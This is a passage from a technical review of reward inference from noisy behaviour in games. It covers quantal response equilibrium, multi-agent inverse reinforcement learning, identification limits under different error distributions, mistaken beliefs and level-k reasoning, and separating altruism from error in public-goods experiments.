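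Yu and colleagues set λ to 1 for every agent, "without loss of generality". Because of the scale ambiguity, this does not worsen the fit, but MA-AIRL then cannot measure error, and any difference in consistency between agents appears as a difference in their inferred rewards. The paper presents LSBRE as a way to handle irrational or computationally bounded experts, but the experiments do not test that claim because their experts were trained to do well and had no known level of error.

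### Soft-Bellman equilibrium and other methods

Chen and colleagues study a narrower class, affine Markov games, in which each player's actions affect only that player's own state and players interact through their rewards. A player's reward for an action in a given state is a base amount b plus a sum, weighted by C, of how often every player visits each state and takes each action there. In a soft-Bellman equilibrium, every player follows the soft Bellman equations with a temperature of 1. There is exactly one such equilibrium if the matrix C + Cᵀ is negative semidefinite, meaning that xᵀ(C + Cᵀ)x is never positive for any vector x. This condition holds for zero-sum interactions but not for a stag hunt.

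The algorithm infers b and C by guessing them, solving for the equilibrium, and adjusting the guess to bring the predicted frequencies closer to the observed ones. Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 short recordings of two predators chasing a prey on a 5 × 5 grid. The squared error in the frequencies fell below 1, while a version without C, which treats the players as unconnected, ended with an average squared error of more than 590.

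Chen and colleagues conclude that accounting for the interaction is important. But any equilibrium with frequencies y is also an equilibrium without interaction if each base reward changes from b to b + Cy. Unless the algorithm's limits on b ruled out this change, the simpler model could have fitted the data equally well, and its large error probably means that the search failed to find the right b. The same substitution shows that b and C cannot be inferred separately from one equilibrium. The recordings came from trained policies, and Chen and colleagues scored the fit to behaviour, not the accuracy of the rewards.

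Bergerson's 2021 review found that most multi-agent methods for imperfect demonstrations extended maximum-entropy IRL, the family to which MA-AIRL belongs. In one study it covers, two people played a game of balancing a ball on a beam. As the researchers added more noise to the measurements, inference stayed reliable for cooperating players but deteriorated for competing ones. This noise represents the observer's errors rather than the players'.

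The methods in the table below all use logit choice in games that unfold over time, but they treat precision differently. Earlier sections describe the two zero-sum methods.

| Method | Games | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL (2019) | General | Fixed at 1 |
| Soft-Bellman equilibrium (2023) | Affine | Fixed at 1 |
| Virk and colleagues (2025) | Zero-sum | Estimated, given the norm of the reward weights |
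| Liao and colleagues (2026) | Zero-sum | Assumed known |

Bergerson also describes Cognition-Aware multi-agent IRL, a method from outside this group that has a coefficient for how closely agents conform to optimal behaviour. According to the review, the method infers each agent's rewards together with its depth of reasoning, meaning how many steps of "what will they expect me to do?" it works through. The method assumes that this depth stays constant, but in recordings of drivers forced to merge, two drivers' apparent depth of reasoning fluctuated while they competed to go first.

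## What if the errors do not follow the logit form?

Every method so far has relied on the logit formula, and therefore on extreme-value shocks, which theorists chose mainly for convenience. An observer who drops this assumption has to make another one about the shocks, because otherwise behaviour in a single game reveals nothing about rewards.

### Errors that fit any behaviour

Theorem 1 of Haile and colleagues states that, in a game with known rewards, any behaviour that gives every action some chance of being chosen is a QRE for some set of shocks that each average zero. The shocks can be independent across actions, or they can have the same distribution for every action. Logit assumes both properties, but the theorem does not guarantee that the shocks can have both at once.

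Suppose action 1 has an expected reward 1 lower than action 2, but the agent chooses it 90 per cent of the time. Let the shock to action 2 be uniform between −7.5 and 7.5. The shock to action 1 is the same number plus 1.5, minus 15 if that total exceeds 7.5. Both shocks are then uniform on the same range and average zero. The shock to action 2 is below 6 with probability 13.5/15 = 90 per cent. In that case the shock to action 1 is 1.5 higher, which outweighs the difference of 1 in expected reward, so the agent chooses action 1. Otherwise the shock to action 1 is 13.5 lower, and the agent chooses action 2. If the range has width w, the agent chooses the worse action with probability 1 − 1.5/w, so a suitable width gives any probability between 0 and 1.

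Goeree and colleagues give a simpler version with independent shocks. Action 2 has no shock, and action 1's shock is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. In a game, the observer can construct shocks for each player in turn while holding the other players' behaviour fixed as observed. Each player then responds to the others' actual behaviour, so the result is an equilibrium.

Rewards that the observer left out could produce shocks something like the +2 and the −18, even though these shocks look contrived. For example, a driver may enjoy speeding on most days but dread it on the few days when police are out.

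### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Haile and colleagues also cite a converse result, which Steven Berry proved in 1994. If the distribution of the shocks is fixed and the shocks can take any size, exactly one set of expected rewards, up to an added constant, produces any given choice probabilities. With logit shocks and λ = 1, an agent who chooses action 1 in 90 per cent of cases must value it ln 9, or about 2.2, more than action 2. The result doesn't cover the wrapped shocks above, because the difference between them takes only two values. With those shocks, the same agent could value action 1 at 1 less than action 2.

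So the assumed distribution of the shocks determines how an observer divides behaviour between reward and error. Haile and colleagues conclude that, under the weak restrictions in their theorem, data from one game contain no information about unknown rewards. They add that this hardly matters to experimenters, who set the payoffs themselves. It does matter in inverse reinforcement learning, where the rewards are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, discussed in a later section, extends the problem from shocks to planners of every kind.

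Shocks with more ordinary distributions distort the inferred rewards less. The table compares three symmetric distributions for the difference between two actions' shocks, all with the same variance as logit at λ = 1. Each entry shows how much better the preferred action must be, given how often the agent chooses the other one.

| Distribution of the difference | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
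| Normal | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Logistic (logit) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 0.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The three agree on which action is better and nearly agree on the size of the gap when the agent chooses the worse action one time in ten. When the agent chooses it once in a thousand times, the largest estimate of the gap is over 40 per cent above the smallest. Rare actions were already the hardest to estimate because they are seldom observed, and more data would not remove this additional uncertainty.

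Errors may also grow with the rewards. Goeree and colleagues point out that if shocks multiply expected rewards instead of adding to them, choice probabilities can follow a power law, with each action's probability proportional to its expected reward raised to some power. Log-odds then depend on the ratio of expected rewards rather than the difference. In the lopsided matching pennies game with logit errors at λ = 1, Row plays Up 89.4 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 31.3 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that Row's smaller prize is 1, and who assumes a power law with exponent 1, would estimate the larger prize at 18.5 when it is 9.

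### Better actions more often

Goeree and colleagues replied to an early version of the theorem by restricting the response rule directly. A regular QRE allows any rule that meets the four conditions described earlier (interiority, continuity, responsiveness and monotonicity). Monotonicity requires agents to choose better actions more often than worse ones, so it excludes an agent who takes the worse action nine times in ten.

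In the lopsided matching pennies game, monotonicity alone excludes four fifths of all possible pairs of rates. Row must play Up at least half the time. If Row played it less, Left would be Column's better action and Column would play it more than half the time. Up would then be Row's better action, so Row would play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Similar reasoning shows that Column must play Left between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. Goeree and colleagues do the same calculation for a similar game and exclude five sixths.

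Logit with one λ for both players is stricter still, because its equilibria form a curve inside that region. The restriction can be severe in larger games. When two players have three actions each, there are four free probabilities, but the logit equilibria still generally form only a set of curves. However, Haile and colleagues warn against assuming that a good logit fit is always impressive. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, logit predicts that each player almost never uses one of the actions, except at low precision, but it allows almost any split between the other two in which the Nash action is at least as common as the other. If each player can have a separate λ, the logit equilibria of the matching pennies game fill the whole region that monotonicity allows.

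These restrictions apply only when the rewards are known. An observer who can choose the rewards freely can always fit logit to a single game, but the logit form becomes testable again if the rewards depend on a few features. In Virk and colleagues' simulated games with ten actions per player, 18 log-odds had to be consistent with the same five feature weights. With real agents, a large misfit would mean that either the features or the logit form was wrong.

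Monotonicity is an assumption about errors. Goeree and colleagues prove that it holds if the shocks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It can fail when some actions have noisier shocks than others. They consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal shocks whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The worst option is then chosen about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. (They put the worst option's share at about a half, which is too high for these variances, but it is still chosen more often than the middle one.) Similarly, a driver might misjudge unfamiliar routes more than familiar ones. An unfamiliar route will then sometimes look far better than it is, and an observer who assumes equally noisy shocks could conclude that the driver likes unfamiliar roads.

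*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) builds a theory on the ranking of actions alone. Agents choose actions more often the better they believe them to be. Their beliefs about the other players may be wrong, as long as those beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the others' actual behaviour does. The theory predicts a region of possible behaviour instead of a point, and that region contains every QRE that satisfies monotonicity. The theory is still testable. For example, in a game with three players and three actions each, any one such region covers less than half a per cent of all possible behaviour. Goeree and Louis say that monotonicity makes the criticism by Haile and colleagues "vacuous". That is fair if the question is whether known rewards restrict behaviour, but monotonicity helps less when the observer doesn't know the rewards, because it gives only the order of the actions.

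### What the ranking reveals

Suppose the observer of the matching pennies game knows that Row's smaller prize is 1 and assumes only monotonicity. Row plays Up more often than Down while Column plays Left 31.3 per cent of the time, so 0.313R must exceed 0.687, where R is the larger prize, and R must be more than about 2.2. If the observer instead assumed logit errors with a known λ of 1, they would infer that R is exactly 9.

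The observer can do better by watching Row against different partners. Row should switch from mostly Down to mostly Up when the partner's rate of Left rises past the point where the two actions are equally good. If Row plays mostly Down against a partner who plays Left 8 per cent of the time, and mostly Up against one who plays it 12 per cent of the time, R lies between 7.3 and 11.5. This works for any monotone response rule and any precision, even if the precision differs between partners.

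The ranking also holds when agents are pooled. If every member of a group has the same expected rewards and chooses the better action more often, the group as a whole also chooses it more often. This includes groups of logit agents with different precisions, which, as we saw earlier, do not follow the logit formula.

A consistent bias would undermine the method. If Row always overrates Up by 0.3, Row switches when the partner plays Left 7 per cent of the time, and the observer wrongly infers that R is 13.3. Hoelzemann and colleagues found such a bias in their matching pennies experiment, where participants overrated whichever action appeared at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6 per cent of the largest reward. When two actions differed in value by less than that, the typical participant would have favoured the top one even if it was worse.

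### Tests across related games

The theorem of Haile and colleagues lets the analyst choose new shocks for every game. If the shocks must stay the same when payoffs change, QRE makes predictions that can fail, whatever distribution the shocks have. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test of this kind. For two games it requires that

Σ (r′(a) − r(a)) (P′(a) − P(a)) ≥ 0,

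where r(a) and P(a) are an action's expected reward and probability in one game, r′(a) and P′(a) are the same quantities in the other, and the sum runs over all of a player's actions. On balance, then, probability has to move towards the actions that have become more rewarding. With only two actions, this means that an action can't become less common when its advantage grows. For three or more games, the test adds similar inequalities for every cycle of games.

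Melo and colleagues had 96 students play four card-matching games with three actions per player. Only Row's payoffs changed from game to game. The pooled data clearly violated the inequalities, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0, and all the violations came from Row's choices. When Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, they rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96.

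They take the contrast as a sign that students differed substantially. But differences in error alone can't explain it, because a mixture of several shock distributions is itself a shock distribution, and the test allows any distribution. If all the students had the same expected rewards and a similar mix of people played each game, the pooled data should have passed. A likelier explanation is that the individual tests were weak, because each student made 40 choices, whereas the smallest dataset in the simulations Melo and colleagues used to check the test had 1,000.

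Their data also violate monotonicity. The table below shows how often Row chose each action in the fourth game and the expected rewards, calculated from the payoffs and Column's observed play.

| Row's action | Expected reward, actual Column | Expected reward, random Column | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 47% |
| 2 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 16.7 | 31% |

Students chose Row's best action least often. An observer who didn't know the payoffs and ranked the actions by how often students chose them would have concluded that Row preferred action 1. Action 1 has the highest expected reward against a Column who chooses at random, so the students may have misjudged Column rather than their own payoffs.

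Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate the shape of the error distribution. They keep Row's payoffs fixed and change Column's, which alters how Column plays. Whatever Row's rewards are, the difference in expected reward between Row's two actions is a linear function of Column's choice probability. Any curve in Row's response must therefore come from the error distribution, so the observer can trace its shape without knowing the rewards. The observer still can't determine the distribution's scale, because of the same scale ambiguity as before, or its centre, because the errors may include a constant bias. The method assumes that the error distribution stays the same when Column's payoffs change, which Haile and colleagues consider more plausible than assuming that it stays the same when Row's own payoffs change.

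In the experiment, 100 students in Vienna each played 200 matching pennies games, with one prize per player varying from game to game. The estimated errors differed clearly from the logistic distribution. Very small and very large errors were more common than under that distribution, and moderate ones were less common, much as in the Laplace row of the earlier table. Differences between students probably explain part of this, since the estimate pools them all. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, logit will tend to understate how much people dislike the actions they almost never take.

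### Risk aversion or noise?

When a logit model with one λ fails to fit, a modeller can change the error model or the objective. In the experiment by Jack Ochs, discussed earlier, a λ that fits Column's rate of Left predicts too high a rate of Up for Row, and the two changes can correct this about equally well.

Either of two changes to the model reproduces both rates exactly. The first gives the players separate precisions, with a λ of 0.52 for Row and 10.2 for Column when the larger prize counts as 1 for both. The second keeps a single λ of 10.2 and makes Row risk averse, so that a prize of m is worth m^0.42 and the smaller prize is worth 56 per cent of the larger one instead of 25 per cent. These numbers are fragile because Row's rate is so close to one half, but the first change makes Row about twenty times less precise than Column, while the second leaves Row equally precise and gives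 it a different utility function.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) changed the objective in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. According to Haile and colleagues, the data rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks, but adding a risk-aversion parameter made the model fit. Hoelzemann and colleagues report that, with the lowest payoff scaled to 0 and the highest to 1, the estimates correspond to a reward of m^0.6 for a payoff of m and a λ of 6.67.

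A better fit alone would be weak evidence, because the model gained a parameter. The estimates of risk aversion are stronger evidence, because they were similar across the games and close to estimates from auctions and individual choices between lotteries. If the parameter only compensated for faults in the logit form, its estimates would be less likely to agree across such different tasks. They could still agree if researchers used similar error models in all of the tasks.

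The choice between the repairs matters to anyone acting for Row. Suppose Row can have 3 for certain or an even chance of 9 or nothing. If Row values a prize of m at m^0.6, the certain 3 is worth 1.93 and the gamble 1.87, so an assistant should take the 3. If Row is risk neutral but careless, the gamble is worth 4.5 against the certain 3, so the assistant should take the gamble.

Hoelzemann and colleagues compared the two repairs by letting the reward for money, the error distribution, or both take almost any shape. Every version failed the test. A smaller statistic in the table means the pooled data depart less from QRE.

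| Reward for money | Errors | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logit | 245.7 |
| Flexible | Logit | 181.5 |
| Linear | Flexible | 94.7 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 93.8 |

Allowing a flexible reward for money helped a good deal when the errors were logit, but made almost no difference once the errors were also flexible. The estimated reward was then close to linear up to about €40, so most of the apparent risk aversion in this experiment came from assuming the wrong form for the errors.

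For individual students, the two assumptions mattered more equally. The rejection rate was 70 per cent with linear rewards and logit errors, about 50 per cent when either assumption alone was relaxed, and the 30 per cent mentioned earlier when both were. Melo and colleagues, whose test allows any error distribution, found that adding risk aversion barely changed their results, though they point out that the payoffs in their experiment varied too little for risk aversion to matter much. Neither experiment shows whether the players in the 2002 paper were risk averse. Refitting the data from those games with a flexible error distribution would test this more directly.

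## Can mistaken beliefs or concern for others be told apart from error?

The students in Melo and colleagues' experiment may have misjudged their opponent rather than their own payoffs, but quantal response equilibrium assumes that players don't misjudge their opponents. Most applications also assume that people care only about their own earnings, so they treat giving up money to help someone else as an error.

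### What a wrong belief does to the inferred reward

Suppose Column plays Left 31.3 per cent of the time, as in the logit equilibrium of the lopsided matching pennies game at λ = 1, but Row expects Left half the time. Row thinks Up is better than Down by 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4, so Row plays Up 98.2 per cent of the time instead of 89.4. An analyst who knows Row's precision and smaller prize, and assumes Row's beliefs are correct, would solve 0.313R − 0.687 = 4 for the larger prize, R, and get about 15 instead of 9.

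More generally, if Row expects Left with probability b and Column plays it with probability L, the analyst infers a prize of 10b/L − 1. If Row expects Left only 10 per cent of the time, Row is indifferent between Up and Down, and the analyst would infer a prize of 2.2.

An analyst who knows the prizes but not the precision would make a different mistake. Row's log-odds are 4 and the true advantage of Up is 2.13, so the analyst would infer a precision of 1.9. Row's false belief would make Row look almost twice as careful as Row is.

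Earlier sections showed that an analyst can learn a lot by watching Row with different partners, but this can fail when Row has mistaken beliefs about them. If Row expects every partner to play Left half the time, Row plays Up 98.2 per cent of the time against all of them. The analyst would conclude that Up is worth 4 more than Down whatever Column does, when it is actually worth 9 more if Column plays Left and 1 less if Column plays Right.

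### Levels of reasoning

Level-k models describe where such beliefs might come from. A level-0 agent chooses at random, and each higher-level agent responds to the level just below its own. In the standard version, every agent above level 0 takes the best action given its beliefs, but the table below uses logit responses at λ = 1. The last column shows the larger prize an analyst would infer from Row's play if Column really plays Left 31.3 per cent of the time.

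| Level | Row expects Left | Row plays Up | Column plays Left | Inferred prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no belief | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.276 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.853 | 0.276 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.853 | 0.330 | 7.8 |

A Row who expects Left half the time could be at level 1 or level 2. As the level rises, play approaches the logit equilibrium at this precision, but the error in the inferred prize changes direction.

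In a cognitive hierarchy model, each agent expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one just below. If levels 0 and 1 are equally common, a level-2 Column expects Row to play Up 74 per cent of the time, so it plays Left 38 per cent of the time instead of 28.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) connects these models to logit choice by letting precision differ between players. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of precision. In truncated QRE, players systematically underestimate how precise the others are. Cognitive hierarchy is a special case of truncated QRE. Level-0 agents are logit agents with zero precision, and higher-level agents have high precision and think everyone else has less.

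The difference matters for inferring rewards. Under heterogeneous QRE, the observer can still put Column's average play into Row's equation, and only Row's precision is in doubt. Under truncated QRE, the observer can't do this because Row responds to a mistaken belief about Column's play. If the observer could assume that Row's belief lies between the truth and 50 per cent, an inferred prize of 15 would mean a true prize between 9 and 15. But this assumption fails for the level-3 Row in the table, who underestimates Column's reasoning and yet expects Left too rarely.

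Rogers and colleagues ran experiments to distinguish the two versions. They found that choices were noisy but responded to payoffs, that players differed from one another, and that in some games players underestimated others. The large experiment by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that players held mistaken beliefs, since a model in which players reason only two steps ahead predicted choices better than logit equilibrium did. But the players in that experiment got no feedback between games, so they had little chance to correct a wrong belief. Drivers who use the same junction every day probably have more accurate beliefs about each other.

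### Inferring rewards without assuming correct beliefs

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) shows how an observer can test whether a player's beliefs are correct. The test relies on an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects the other player's behavior but does not directly affect the player's own rewards. For a firm, this might be a cost that only its rival pays. The results cover games that unfold over time, but the logic is easier to follow in a one-shot game.

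Suppose Row and Column play a game on three kinds of day, A, B and C. The kind of day changes Column's payoffs but not Row's, and both players know which kind it is. Row has accurate beliefs on A and C days but not on B days.

| Day | Column plays Left | Row expects Left | Row plays Up | Row's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 31.3% | 50% | 98.2% | 4 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 99.3% | 5 |

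Row's log-odds are a linear function of Row's belief. They rise by 4 from A to B, which is 80 per cent of the rise from A to C. Row's rewards and precision both cancel out of this ratio. If Row's beliefs were correct, the change in Column's actual rate of Left from A to B would therefore also be 80 per cent of the change from A to C, but it is 21.3/50, or 43 per cent. The observer can conclude that at least one of Row's beliefs is wrong, without knowing Row's rewards or which belief it is.

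To identify the rewards, the observer needs to know some of the beliefs. According to a working-paper version of *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, it is sufficient that the exclusion restriction holds and that the observer has consistent estimates of beliefs at several values of the special variable. In the example, suppose the observer knows that Row's beliefs are correct on days A and C, perhaps because those days are common and Row is well practised on them. With λ = 1, Row's log-odds on those two days imply that Up is worth 9 more than Down against Left and 1 less against Right. Row's log-odds on day B then imply that Row gives Left a 50 per cent chance that day.

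The test can miss a bias that scales all differences between beliefs by the same factor. Suppose Row's beliefs are always halfway between the truth and 50 per cent, so that Row expects Left 30, 41 and 55 per cent of the time on the three kinds of day. All differences between beliefs are half what they should be, so the ratio is still 43 per cent and the test detects no error. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would infer that Up is better than Down by 6.5 against Left and by 1.5 against Right, although Up is actually worse by 1 against Right. This gap is serious because Row's bias, expecting others to be more random than they are, is similar to the one Rogers and colleagues found.

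Data on rewards from another source would help. In later work on competing firms, Aguirregabiria also considers what an observer can identify with data on consumers' demand or firms' costs.

### Kindness or confusion

Economists have studied concern for others most directly in public-goods games. Each player gets some tokens and can keep them or contribute them to the group. A contributed token pays something to every member, including the contributor, but the contributor gets back less than a kept token is worth. Players who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, whatever they expect the others to do. Wrong beliefs about the others can't explain why such players would contribute, so the main remaining explanations for contributions are error and concern for others.

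Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, put both into one equilibrium model. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, estimated a model of this kind from an experiment. In its simplest form, a player's reward is

own earnings + α × (sum of the others' earnings),

where α is the player's altruism, and choices follow the logit formula with temperature τ.

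In the experiment, 32 students each made ten decisions without feedback. They had 25 tokens per decision, worth 5 cents each if kept. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of a group of two or four. In one treatment, each contributed token cost the student 3 cents and gave three other people 2 cents each. The average contribution in that treatment was 4.9 tokens. Many combinations of altruism and temperature predict that average, and they all predict the same distribution of contributions. The table compares three of these combinations with the results of another treatment, in which each contributed token cost the student 1 cent and gave one other person 12 cents.

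| Altruism α | Temperature τ (cents) | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| 0.12 | 13 | 4.9 | 14.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Observed | | 4.9 | 14.5 |

An observer who saw only the first treatment could not tell a selfish, careless student from a fairly generous and careful one, but the second treatment separates them. Using all ten treatments, Goeree, Holt and Laury estimated τ at 19 cents and α at 0.10, which means the typical student would give up at most 10 cents to give someone else a dollar.

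The design separates altruism from error by varying the cost to the giver and the benefit to others independently. In a standard public-goods game, a more valuable public good both lowers the net cost of contributing and increases the benefit to others, which mixes the two effects. Here, in groups of two with a cost of 1 cent, raising the benefit to the other person from 2 to 12 cents raised the average contribution from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens. Selfish logit players would have contributed the same amount in both cases, because a contributor's own earnings depended on the contribution in the same way. Monotonicity, the assumption that players choose better actions more often, also implies that selfish players contribute less than 12.5 of their 25 tokens on average if smaller contributions are always better for them. Average contributions exceeded 14 tokens in two of the ten treatments.

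The evidence for error is less direct. Contributions rose when the cost of contributing fell from 3 cents to 1, as the logit formula predicts. But they would also rise if nobody made errors and people differed in altruism, because the lower cost would make contributing worthwhile for more of them. Goeree, Holt and Laury therefore estimated a separate α for each student. The estimates ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, but the temperature fell only from 19 to 17, so differences in altruism account for little of the apparent noise. Some of the rest may come from the model's linear form. A linear altruist who made no errors would contribute everything or nothing, so under the model every contribution in between is an error.

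Some evidence contradicts the linear form. Students contributed 7.7 tokens on average when each token gave 6 cents to one person, but 4.9 when it gave 2 cents to each of three people at the same cost. The linear model predicts 6.4 in both cases. A model in which altruism depends non-linearly on earnings predicts 6.7 and 5.6.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, separated kindness from confusion by removing the reward for kindness. Groups of five played ten rounds, with new groups each round. Each player had 60 tokens. A token paid one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every group member if contributed. In one condition, players received money according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best strategy, but contributing could no longer make the group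 better off. Andreoni counted anyone who still contributed as confused. Because knowing one's rank might change behaviour, players in a third condition learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

| Condition | Share of tokens contributed | Share of players contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44% | 72% |
| Told their rank, paid their earnings | 23% | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 13% | 26% |

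Andreoni attributed an average of 43 per cent of cooperation across rounds to kindness and 33 per cent to confusion. The remaining 23 per cent disappeared when players learned their rank, and could be due to either kindness or confusion. Confusion's share of cooperation fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last.

These shares depend on the assumption that paying by rank changes only the reward for kindness. Andreoni points out that the more complicated payments might confuse people further, which would make kindness look less common than it is. One player in this condition gave away all his tokens in later rounds to "give others a chance", and the method counted him as confused. The method also classifies players by whether they contribute at all, so it does not estimate a weight on other people's earnings that an observer could use in another game.

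Researchers also disagree about why contributions fall over time. Andreoni suggested that kind players become frustrated when others don't reciprocate, but Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, found that falling confusion could explain the whole decline. Confusion may also explain why some people contribute more when others do. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* cites as evidence two experiments in which people played against computers, so nobody else gained from their contributions.

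In most public-goods games, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing and can't contribute less, so any random error looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, made errors possible in both directions. Before each decision, each player privately drew a value between 1 and 20 for keeping a token. Contributing it gave each of the four group members a fixed amount, which was 3, 6, 10 or 15 depending on the session. When the private value was lower than that amount, even a selfish player did better by contributing, so keeping the token was a mistake or an act of spite.

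This design separates kindness from error by estimating them from different features of the data. As the private value of a token rises, players switch from contributing it to keeping it. The switch point shows how much they are willing to give up, and the exceptions on either side show how noisy their decisions are. Under the best-fitting rule, players contributed when a kept token was worth up to 1.1 times their own return from contributing, and 12.5 per cent of decisions broke this rule. A selfish player would switch at 1.0. In a group of four, if altruism explains the whole difference, a switch at 1.1 corresponds to an α of only about 0.03.

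That is about a third of the estimate by Goeree, Holt and Laury, and the studies also disagree about the motive. The published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997), found a small "warm glow", a pleasure in giving that does not depend on how much it helps, and rejected altruism. Goeree, Holt and Laury found altruism and, once their model included it, no significant warm glow. Their experiment tests the motive more directly because it changed the benefit to others while holding the giver's cost fixed. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's design, a more valuable public good also raised the giver's own return.

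All three experiments relied on payments that the researchers had set. An observer of people at work doesn't know what each of them gains or loses, so a favour to a colleague may be altruism, an error or something the person enjoys doing.

### When nobody's rewards are known

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer both altruism and each agent's own, or intrinsic, rewards from behaviour in Markov games. They write agent i's reward in state s as

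rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αᵢ × (average of rₖ(s, aₖ) over the other agents k).

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 1 cares about the others' average intrinsic reward as much as its own, and one with a negative α wants the others to do badly. The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others.

Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action. In a one-shot game, nothing an altruist did could affect another agent's reward, so it would behave like a selfish agent. Altruism appears only when an agent changes the state for others, as when a chef leaves a tomato within a colleague's reach.

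Suppose a chef often passes tomatoes to a colleague who likes cooking. The chef may care about the colleague or may like having tomatoes on that side of the kitchen. If the chef stops when paired with someone who doesn't care about cooking, altruism is the better explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a theorem based on this idea. When the observer sees only one group, a shaping ambiguity remains even if the altruism levels are known. If the observer sees every agent in two groups, and the two sets of partners make the agent's actions affect future states in sufficiently different ways, the observer can identify each altruism level exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. The condition on the groups is a rank condition like the one Cao and colleagues use for two environments, except that the partners change instead of the environment. If there is one more agent than a group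 needs, as few as three groups can be enough.

The theorem assumes that all agents are in a QRE with the same known precision. It also requires the other agents' rewards to vary across outcomes, because concern for an agent whose reward is always the same has no effect on behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe QRE as unique for given rewards, which is not true in general, but their identification argument doesn't depend on this because it starts from observed behaviour.

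Their main method first estimates how each agent behaves in each group, then looks for rewards and altruism levels that make this behaviour close to a logit response to the other agents' behaviour. They tested it on simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. In the first test, agents played randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. In the second, two of three chefs worked together in a simulated kitchen, and all three were selfish or slightly antisocial, with α between −0.25 and 0. The table gives squared errors, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. Each method had the same total amount of data.

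| Data | Altruism, random games | Altruism, kitchen | Intrinsic rewards, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| One group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.225 |

Using data from several groups clearly helped, but the kitchen result for altruism is less impressive than it looks. The method allowed α to lie between −5 and 5. If random guessing means drawing from that whole range, always guessing zero would score about 0.0025 in the kitchen, better than the method did. The results for intrinsic rewards are stronger. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred intrinsic rewards to build an artificial partner for a chef, with an adjustable level of altruism. Making this partner more altruistic increased the chef's reward almost as much as if the partner had known the true rewards. When the rewards came from an existing method that used data from only one group, making the partner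 more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

Prior assumptions also contributed to these results. A second method, which solves for the QRE directly, had an altruism error of only 0.059 in the random games with a single group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. When the researchers made their prior over rewards nearly uniform, estimates of intrinsic rewards became no better than guessing.

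All the simulated agents were in a QRE, so the tests do not show what happens when beliefs are wrong. A chef who leaves no tomatoes out because he wrongly expects his colleague to ignore them could look selfish or even hostile.

The agents also shared a single precision, and the estimates of altruism depend on that assumption. Suppose two chefs both have α = 0.2, but the first is twice as precise as the second. An observer who assumes equal precision will infer intrinsic rewards that are too large for the first chef relative to the second, and will estimate their altruism at 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. With three or more chefs, the observer could in principle estimate each one's precision separately by assuming that each chef cares equally about all the others. But if the other chefs all care twice as much about one popular chef as about each other, the observer will overestimate the popular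 chef's intrinsic rewards by a factor of two and underestimate that chef's precision by the same factor.

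## Do these methods recover rewards that the experimenter already knows?

Laboratory games allow a direct test of reward inference because the experimenter sets the payment for each outcome. The experimenter records how people play, hides some of the payments from the estimator, and compares the estimates with the true amounts. Merlo and Palfrey (2013) named this method "concealed parameter recovery" in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*.

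Simulations like those of Virk and colleagues can't replace this test, because simulated agents choose by the same formula that the estimator assumes. With real players, an estimate can be wrong because the error model, the assumed objective, or both are wrong. The test also has a weakness, because payments can differ from rewards. If someone enjoys winning, an estimate that correctly includes the enjoyment will seem wrong because it doesn't match the payments.

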